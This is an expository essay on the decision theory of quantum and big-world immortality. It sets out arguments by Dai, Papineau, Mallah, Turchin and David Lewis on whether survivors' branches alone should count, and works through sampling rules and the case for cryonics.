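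Suppose the woman averages over survivors when she thinks about herself, but weighs every branch when she thinks about her family, who outlive her. If their bereavement is a loss of 4 by her values, accepting the gamble scores 11 − 0.5 × 4, or 9, and refusing scores 10. Any loss above 2 makes her refuse, even though she ignores her own death.

Now suppose there is no gamble, only an ordinary 1 per cent risk of dying this year. Insurance costs her 0.02 and would be worth 3 to her family if she died. If she counts her family's welfare, she should buy it, because the expected benefit is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, which exceeds the cost. If she counts only her own, she pays 0.02 for a benefit she will never experience. A selfish person in a single universe has no use for life insurance either, so of Levy's two examples, only the gamble depends on discarding branches.

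### Why death hurts

Part of the gamble's appeal is that the woman would feel nothing. In *why is death painful?*, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 June 1999, Dai suggested why this might mislead people. Evolution could have kept our ancestors alive by making the circumstances that lead to death painful, or by making people consider what each action would do to their measure and avoid any that reduced it. It used pain, presumably because that was easier.

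Pain is a good enough guide to dangers that hurt, but it gives no warning of a death that nobody feels, even though the loss of measure is the same. People may find such a death less alarming only because pain doesn't warn them of it. Dai concluded that anyone who recommends the gamble needs a new justification for ignoring measure, and he didn't think there was one. He also said that people have no duty to care about their measure, but that there is no reason why they shouldn't. This is a weaker claim than saying it is irrational to accept the gamble, and it fits his later view that measure is a matter of caring.

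Finney replied the same day, worried that this proved too much. If people shouldn't ignore their measure, they also seem obliged to increase it, perhaps by recording their thoughts in great detail so that future technology could replay them. He asked whether failing to do this was almost as bad as accepting the gamble.

One can resist the comparison by valuing the lives of people who exist without wanting more copies of them. But many-worlds makes this harder to state, because the woman's future selves in different branches are themselves something like copies. Roko, in *MWI, copies and probability*, quotes Dai's summary of the difficulty as three intuitions that can't all be right:

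- Extra copies of us in other quantum branches are valuable.
- Extra copies that are merely somewhere else in space are not.
- We ought to value both kinds in the same way.

Dai equated giving up the first intuition with the "quantum immortality" position. Roko seemed to give up the second. Giving up the third would make our values rather arbitrary, since Dai saw no morally relevant difference between the two kinds of copy. But it would let the woman refuse the gamble and ignore Finney's obligation.

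### Papineau's argument

Papineau was answering Peter J. Lewis, who imagines that you are invited to join Schrödinger's cat in its box. You have an even chance of surviving, and if you decline, you risk an unpleasant but nonfatal punishment. Peter Lewis argued that believers in many minds, a close relative of many-worlds, should accept because their only successor will be unharmed. David Lewis, the defender of modal realism, reached a similar conclusion about many-worlds in a 2001 lecture and regarded it as a reason to wish the theory false.

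According to Papineau, the disagreement is over whether you should consider only the good and bad results that your successors will experience, or all good and bad results, whether or not you have a successor to experience them. Under the second principle, a believer in many-worlds makes the same choices about deadly risks as everybody else. Papineau looks for a reason to prefer the first principle and doesn't find one.

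One possible reason is that only experiences have value, so a branch where you experience nothing is neither good nor bad. Papineau replies that people can care about things they will never experience, such as whether a secret garden will flourish after their death. Decisions also depend on comparisons, and a branch without your future experiences is worse than one with them even if its value is zero. The table's 5.5 already counts death as zero. The argument would also apply to an ordinary deadly gamble in a single universe, where you would either survive, which is good, or die, which supposedly wouldn't matter, yet nobody thinks this makes the gamble attractive.

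Papineau takes more seriously the possibility that the future divides into branches only where minds experience it, in which case there is no branch in which you are dead. He accepts that you would then have no reason to stay out of the box. But in most versions of many-worlds, physical processes define the branches, so they continue without you. A version that made branches depend on minds would also imply that there is no danger in an act that would probably destroy all sentient life, which counts against it.

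To make the loss easier to see, Mallah supposes that the people in the losing branches take a few minutes to die. During those minutes, some of the woman's successors are unharmed and others are dying, and taking the gamble was obviously a mistake. Afterward, the survivors are in exactly the same physical state as if the deaths had been instantaneous. They gain nothing from the deaths, because consciousness doesn't move from the dead to the living. For the total amount of consciousness to stay constant, the amount in the surviving branches would have to double when the people in the losing branches died, although nothing physical passes between them.

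### Would surviving prove anything?

Tegmark thought that a survivor of ten rounds could reject, with about 99.9 per cent confidence, the theories in which only one result occurs. The survivor could never convince anyone else, because other people would have no special reason to be surprised by her luck.

Mallah argues that even a survivor learns nothing about whether many-worlds is true. Suppose that 200 of the world's 10 billion people take the gamble, each with even odds of survival. About 100 survive if there is a single universe, and half of their measure survives if there are many. Survivors make up about 100 in 10 billion people on both theories, so finding oneself among them doesn't favour either theory.

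*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that believers in many-worlds can't easily say this. Many of them explain why the constants of physics permit life by supposing that the constants vary between universes and that observers can exist only in suitable ones. The philosopher Roger White objects that other universes don't make it any more likely that *this* one permits life. In a 2004 paper, Papineau similarly argued that the survivor learns that *she* survived, not just that somebody did, and that many-worlds doesn't make this more likely. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that either both arguments succeed or both fail. Both also require "this universe" or "I" to refer to something beyond physical and psychological facts, and Everett's more austere followers deny that there is any such thing.

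Mallah distinguishes the cases because if the only universe had constants that didn't permit life, there would be no observers, whereas billions of people exist whether or not the woman survives. He grants that if she were the only observer who had ever existed, surviving many rounds would support many-worlds. Even then, she should refuse another round, because it would halve her remaining measure just as the first one did.

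### The case for counting only survivors

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* also gives the best defence of the averaging rule. It distinguishes two questions the woman might ask. The first is what she should expect to happen, which she answers using the ordinary quantum weights. The second is which futures she should expect to find herself in, and only branches that contain her are relevant to that. She leaves the other branches out rather than scoring them at zero, much as someone wondering what home she could give a child leaves out the futures in which she is childless.

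This avoids Papineau's first reply, because a branch that is left out can't be compared with anything. It also avoids his complaint about a single universe, where the woman might have no successor, because in many-worlds she is certain to have one. The defence applies only to what she wants for the sake of her own experiences, so she may still refuse the gamble for her family's sake.

The proofs by Deutsch and Wallace cannot settle the matter either. They show how an agent should weigh a given set of rewards, but the dispute is about whether her death belongs in the set. Wallace does not claim to have a decisive argument against the averaging rule. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* concludes that the two sides want different things, and that calling one of them irrational would require an extra axiom about what people may value.

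That is a fair description of the logic, but the comparison with the child shows why the defence is a poor guide to action. What home the child would have is a different question from whether to have a child, just as what your survivors will experience is a different question from whether to take the gamble. People who face a dangerous river in a single universe can ask both questions too, and knowing that anyone who gets across will be fine doesn't tell them whether to cross.

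Hardly anyone has the values that the defence depends on. The physicist Sean Carroll points out that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting, apart from the grief it would cause others. Mallah reports that whenever he questioned people who favoured the gamble, they turned out to want more total experience and had not realized that the gamble would reduce it. His evidence comes from his own arguments with them, but it suggests that the values behind the averaging rule are rarer than the belief that the gamble is safe.

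Even someone who did have these values would need to be very confident about physics. If many-worlds is false, the woman simply has an even chance of dying, and the gamble is worth 5.5 to her. If she gives many-worlds a probability of p, accepting scores

11 × p + 5.5 × (1 − p)

This exceeds 10 only if p is above about 82 per cent, and support for many-worlds among physicists is far below that level. In an informal poll that Tegmark reported in 1997, it received 8 of 48 votes.

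The calculation also assumes that every branch ends in either perfect health or instant death. Suppose she is certain of many-worlds, but more than a fifth of the losing branches leave her alive with injuries that halve the value of her life. Because she survives in those branches, the averaging rule includes them, and the average falls below 10.

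## Survival through distant duplicates

The woman in the quantum gamble could hope to survive only if many-worlds was true. A large enough universe seems to offer the same hope without branching, including to people dying of ordinary causes. Suppose a patient with a severe infection falls asleep tonight and dies without waking. If space is large enough, or if every program runs, people elsewhere fall asleep with exactly her thoughts and memories, and some of them recover. Turchin calls the idea that she survives as one of them "big world immortality."

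The argument has four steps:

1. A human mind has a finite number of possible states. Turchin starts from an estimate that conscious memory holds about 2.5 gigabytes, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ different minds. In an endless and varied universe, each of them occurs again and again.
2. Some of the people who share the patient's state of mind have a milder infection than they realise, and they wake in the morning.
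3. Anyone who wakes with her memories and character continues her life in every way that matters. She doesn't need the same atoms or the same soul.
4. There is no experience of being dead, so the only mornings she can expect to experience are those on which somebody like her wakes.

The first two steps are claims about the universe, which has to be varied as well as large, because endless copies of one hopeless case would not help. Turchin imagines a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. She survives only if the universe contains another pilot in the same state of mind who is rescued by aliens or is only dreaming. The all-computations view guarantees this variety because, for every possible rescue, some program runs it, though perhaps with very little weight.

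Turchin treats the third step, which is about personal identity, as more a decision than a fact. He compares it to Derek Parfit's teleporter, which scans a traveller on Earth, destroys her and builds an exact copy on Mars. Turchin argues that anyone willing to use the teleporter should also accept survival through a copy that already exists. Mallah accepts survival by teleporter but rejects survival through existing copies, because the teleporter builds a replacement for the traveller it destroys. When the patient dies, nobody is built to replace her, and the people who recover would have woken anyway.

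### Branches and duplicates

In the quantum version, the survivor grows out of the patient, because the state of her brain tonight causes the state of the survivor's brain tomorrow. In the big-world version, the person who wakes has a separate past and would have woken even if the patient had never been born. Turchin concludes that the two versions need different theories of identity:

| What survival requires | Can she survive in a quantum branch? | Can she survive as a distant duplicate? |
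|---|---|---|
| A mind with the same information | Yes | Yes |
| An unbroken chain of causes from her present mind | Yes | No |

He thinks the big-world version has better support from physics, because leading cosmological theories imply a very large universe, while nobody can currently test many-worlds. The big-world version therefore assumes less about physics than the many-worlds version does, though it assumes more about identity.

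The two versions also differ in what the patient can be uncertain about. Mallah imagines a huge universe without quantum branching, in which identical people on many planets take the same deadly risk and half of them die. Each is a separate person, so each faces an ordinary one-in-two chance of dying. The patient is likewise in one particular bed, even if she can't tell which. If one in a million of the people with her thoughts will recover, her chance of being one of them is one in a million.

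To avoid this conclusion, she has to deny that she is in any particular bed and identify herself with all the duplicates at once. An updateless agent does something similar when it chooses for all its instances. But choosing for all of them doesn't imply that the ones who die lose nothing.

### Two rules for sampling observer-moments

The fourth step depends on how one samples observer-moments. There are two rival rules:

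- **Relative sampling:** your next observer-moment is a random draw from those that continue your present one, in proportion to their weight.
- **Absolute sampling:** your present observer-moment is a random draw from all observer-moments, in proportion to their weight. UDASSA is one version of this.

Suppose the patient's moments tonight have a total weight of 1, and her waking moments tomorrow have a total weight of one millionth. Under relative sampling, she rescales that millionth to 1 and is certain she will wake. Under absolute sampling, she concludes only that very few of her moments come after tonight, which doesn't determine what she will experience next.

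Both rules are compatible with an endless life. Suppose a person's weight stays constant for 80 years and then halves every year. The later years have a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which equals the weight of one earlier year. Under relative sampling, she should always expect another year. Under absolute sampling, she has only a 1 in 81 chance of finding herself older than 80. A reply in the forum discussion *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* similarly says that a person may have moments in the arbitrarily distant future, but that nearly all of the person's weight lies within a few decades of the present.

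Relative sampling seems to need the flow of consciousness from the dead to the living that Mallah rejected in the quantum gamble. In his example of distant duplicates, Bob lived long ago, and a million exact copies of him later evolved on other planets. If their total consciousness had to equal the first Bob's, each copy would have only a millionth as much consciousness as an ordinary person. It is hard to see why a stranger's life in the distant past should have this effect. A defender of relative sampling can give up the flow and treat the rule as a preference, like the averaging rule for the quantum gamble, but that gives nobody else a reason to share the preference.

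### David Lewis's forecast

David Lewis's 2001 lecture, published after his death in 2004 as *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, applies relative sampling to quantum branches. According to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, he argued that the cat should ignore the branches in which it dies and divide its expectations among the others. The same reasoning applies to people, so if many-worlds is true, we should expect to live forever.

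Lewis had held the central idea since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to transmit its customers but really duplicated them and killed the originals. He didn't think this was very wicked, provided it was painless. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote in a letter. "Who needs two?" But the company's machine, like the Mars teleporter, starts with one customer and ends with one, so the story doesn't show that a person should be indifferent to a loss of weight.

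*Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post, suggests that expectations can also be negative. Someone about to split in two, with one successor killed at once, might divide her expectations evenly between the two and expect no further experiences as the one who is killed. Lewis's theory of identity strengthens this reply, because it holds that two people share a body before the split and one of them dies. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* points out that on his theory, unlike its main rivals, there is therefore already a group of potential victims before the event. If they all think "I will survive", some of them are wrong.

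*Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) describes Lewis's forecast as a future in which we are crippled, lonely and deathly ill but never dead. This follows from relative sampling if most people who survive a deadly illness are left with lasting damage. Suppose, of every 1,000 units of weight entering a crisis, 990 end in death, 9 in survival with lasting damage, and 1 in full recovery. The patient should then be 90 per cent confident of lasting damage. After three such crises, her chance of having escaped damage is one in a thousand.

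In *Should we fear quantum torment?*, Aranyosi (2012) accepts quantum immortality but disputes that it would bring torment. According to Turchin, he mainly argues that an expected future requires consciousness, not just life. The patient should therefore also ignore branches in which she stays alive but never regains consciousness. If that removes 6 of the 9 damaged units, her chance of damage falls from 90 to 75 per cent, which is still high. Turchin adds that many painful conditions leave consciousness intact. Aranyosi also argues that someone who keeps crossing a dangerous road should expect to avoid serious accidents, not to barely survive them. This argument doesn't help the patient, because she already has the infection.

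### Why aren't we older?

Mallah argues that if our lives went on forever, we should expect to find ourselves far older than we are. An infinite afterlife would contain infinitely more observer-moments than a normal lifespan, so the probability of finding ourselves within a normal lifespan would be zero. Since we do, Mallah concludes that there is no such afterlife. Tegmark had noticed a similar problem, writing that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet".

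The argument uses absolute sampling, and under that rule it excludes an endless life of undiminished weight, but not the life whose weight halves every year after 80. Mallah allows for such a tail but denies that it is immortality in any meaningful sense. For someone who accepts relative sampling, however, the tail is all that immortality requires. She has no reason to be surprised that she is 40 now, because everyone who reaches 400 must first be 40.

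Mallah's reasoning also has an odd consequence for medicine. Suppose a new drug will either do nothing or let everyone live for 8,000 years instead of 80, and the trials suggest that these are equally likely. If the drug works, only one in a hundred observer-moments belongs to somebody under 80. A 40-year-old who regards her present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments should therefore conclude that the odds are 100 to 1 against the drug. The self-indication assumption avoids this result, because there are equally many 40-year-olds whether or not the drug works. The argument from our age therefore depends on which sampling rule we use.

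Tegmark's own answer was that people usually die gradually, becoming less and less self-aware, while the quantum gamble requires an abrupt death. Mallah replied that fading in one branch does not increase the weight of the fully conscious survivors in other branches, which keeps shrinking. That is correct as a claim about how much consciousness remains. But under relative sampling, what the patient should expect depends on which moments continue the present one, and slightly dimmer moments do. If they have most of the weight, the patient should expect to fade.

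### Turchin's answer to declining weight

Turchin gives two replies to the objection that the survivor's weight keeps falling. First, the fall doesn't matter to someone who cares only about what she will feel. Second, weight can rise again when different people become alike.

Turchin gives the example of two women whose minds are identical except for one memory. Alice 1 remembers that her first cup was green, and Alice 2 remembers that hers was yellow. If both forget the colour, they have the same mind, which Turchin counts as a doubling of Alice 1's measure. If one of them then died, the measure would only return to its earlier level. Forgetting 1,000 bits would multiply the measure by about 10³⁰⁰, enough to make up for nearly a thousand halvings. Since minds become simpler near death, he thinks merging could offset the decline in measure, at least among distant duplicates, but he isn't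 sure that it works for quantum branches.

This looks like an accounting error. Two women were alive before they forgot the cup, and only one is alive at the end. Alice 1's measure doubled because her description came to fit Alice 2 as well, who already existed. Turchin acknowledges that, by this logic, a person could gain a larger share of the universe by hitting her head with a stone. He takes this absurdity as a reason not to multiply values by measure. But adding up the measure-weighted value of both women's lives gives no increase when they forget, and a loss when one of them dies.

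### The case for cryonics

Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Turchin supposes that it has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, and that a person's chance of living to 2100 without it is one in a million. If she signs up, cryonics accounts for about 99.9 per cent of her surviving weight in 2100. Someone certain of immortality should therefore expect cryonics to succeed. Turchin gives immortality a probability of one half, which he admits is arbitrary, and concludes that her chance of success rises from 0.1 to 50 per cent.

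He also argues that signing up for cryonics replaces the miserable old age that Lewis feared with a good outcome. But if she signs up, the miserable survivors still exist with the same weight as before, and cryonics only adds happier ones. Suppose revival is worth 100 to her and surviving unaided is worth −100.

| Rule | Score without cryonics | Score with cryonics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over survivors | −100 | 99.8 | 199.8 |
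| Weigh every future | −0.0001 | 0.0999 | 0.1 |

If signing up costs 1, she should do it under the first rule but not under the second. The second calculation would be almost the same for someone who believed in only one universe. Turchin adds that UDT favours cryonics because people who reason alike would all sign up, which would give companies more money for research. If this doubled the chance of success, the gain in the second row would rise to about 0.2. It is legitimate to count this effect, but in this example the gain would still be less than the cost of 1.

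### What the patient's choice can change

The duplicates who recover without help exist whatever the patient does, but her decision can change the weight of good results, as it could at the pond. Suppose that earlier in her illness a doctor offered her an antibiotic that causes nausea. Of the people in her position, 0.2 by weight recover without it, 0.3 recover only if they take it, and 0.5 die either way. Taking it raises the weight of recovery from 0.2 to 0.5, so she should take it unless the nausea is bad enough to outweigh 0.3 of the value of recovering.

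If a patient averages only over the futures she survives, she expects to recover with or without the antibiotic, so it seems to give her nausea and no benefit. Turchin similarly writes that a believer in immortality who has cancer should prefer risky surgery, which ends in either remission or death, to long chemotherapy. If the patient instead counts every future, she should choose the treatment with better overall results, as she would in a single universe.

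Very long futures are a harder case. Suppose a standard treatment gives her five more good years in every universe. An experimental treatment cures ageing and gives her ten million good years in universes that make up a millionth of the total weight, but kills her at once in all the others. The choice depends on how the value of a life grows with its length.

| Value of a future | Standard treatment | Experimental treatment | Choice |
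|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per year, without limit | 5 | 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 | Experimental |
| One unit per year, up to 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001 | Standard |
| Grows as log₂(1 + years), without limit | 2.6 | 23.3 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.00002 | Standard |

With a limit of 1,000, no future is long enough to justify the experimental treatment. The limit would have to exceed five million for a millionth of the weight to outweigh five certain years. Logarithmic value also favours the standard treatment here, but because it has no limit, a future longer than about 2^(2.6 million) years would reverse the choice. The drawback of a limit is that a patient who stops counting at 1,000 years has no reason to prefer ten million years to 1,000, even when both are certain.

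The same arithmetic applies to Lewis's forecast. Suppose a miserable life begins with a millionth of the weight, never ends, and loses half its remaining weight every year. Its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … millionths of a year, or two millionths, about the same as one minute of misery at full weight. If each year were twice as bad as the one before, every year would count as much as the first, and the total would be infinite.
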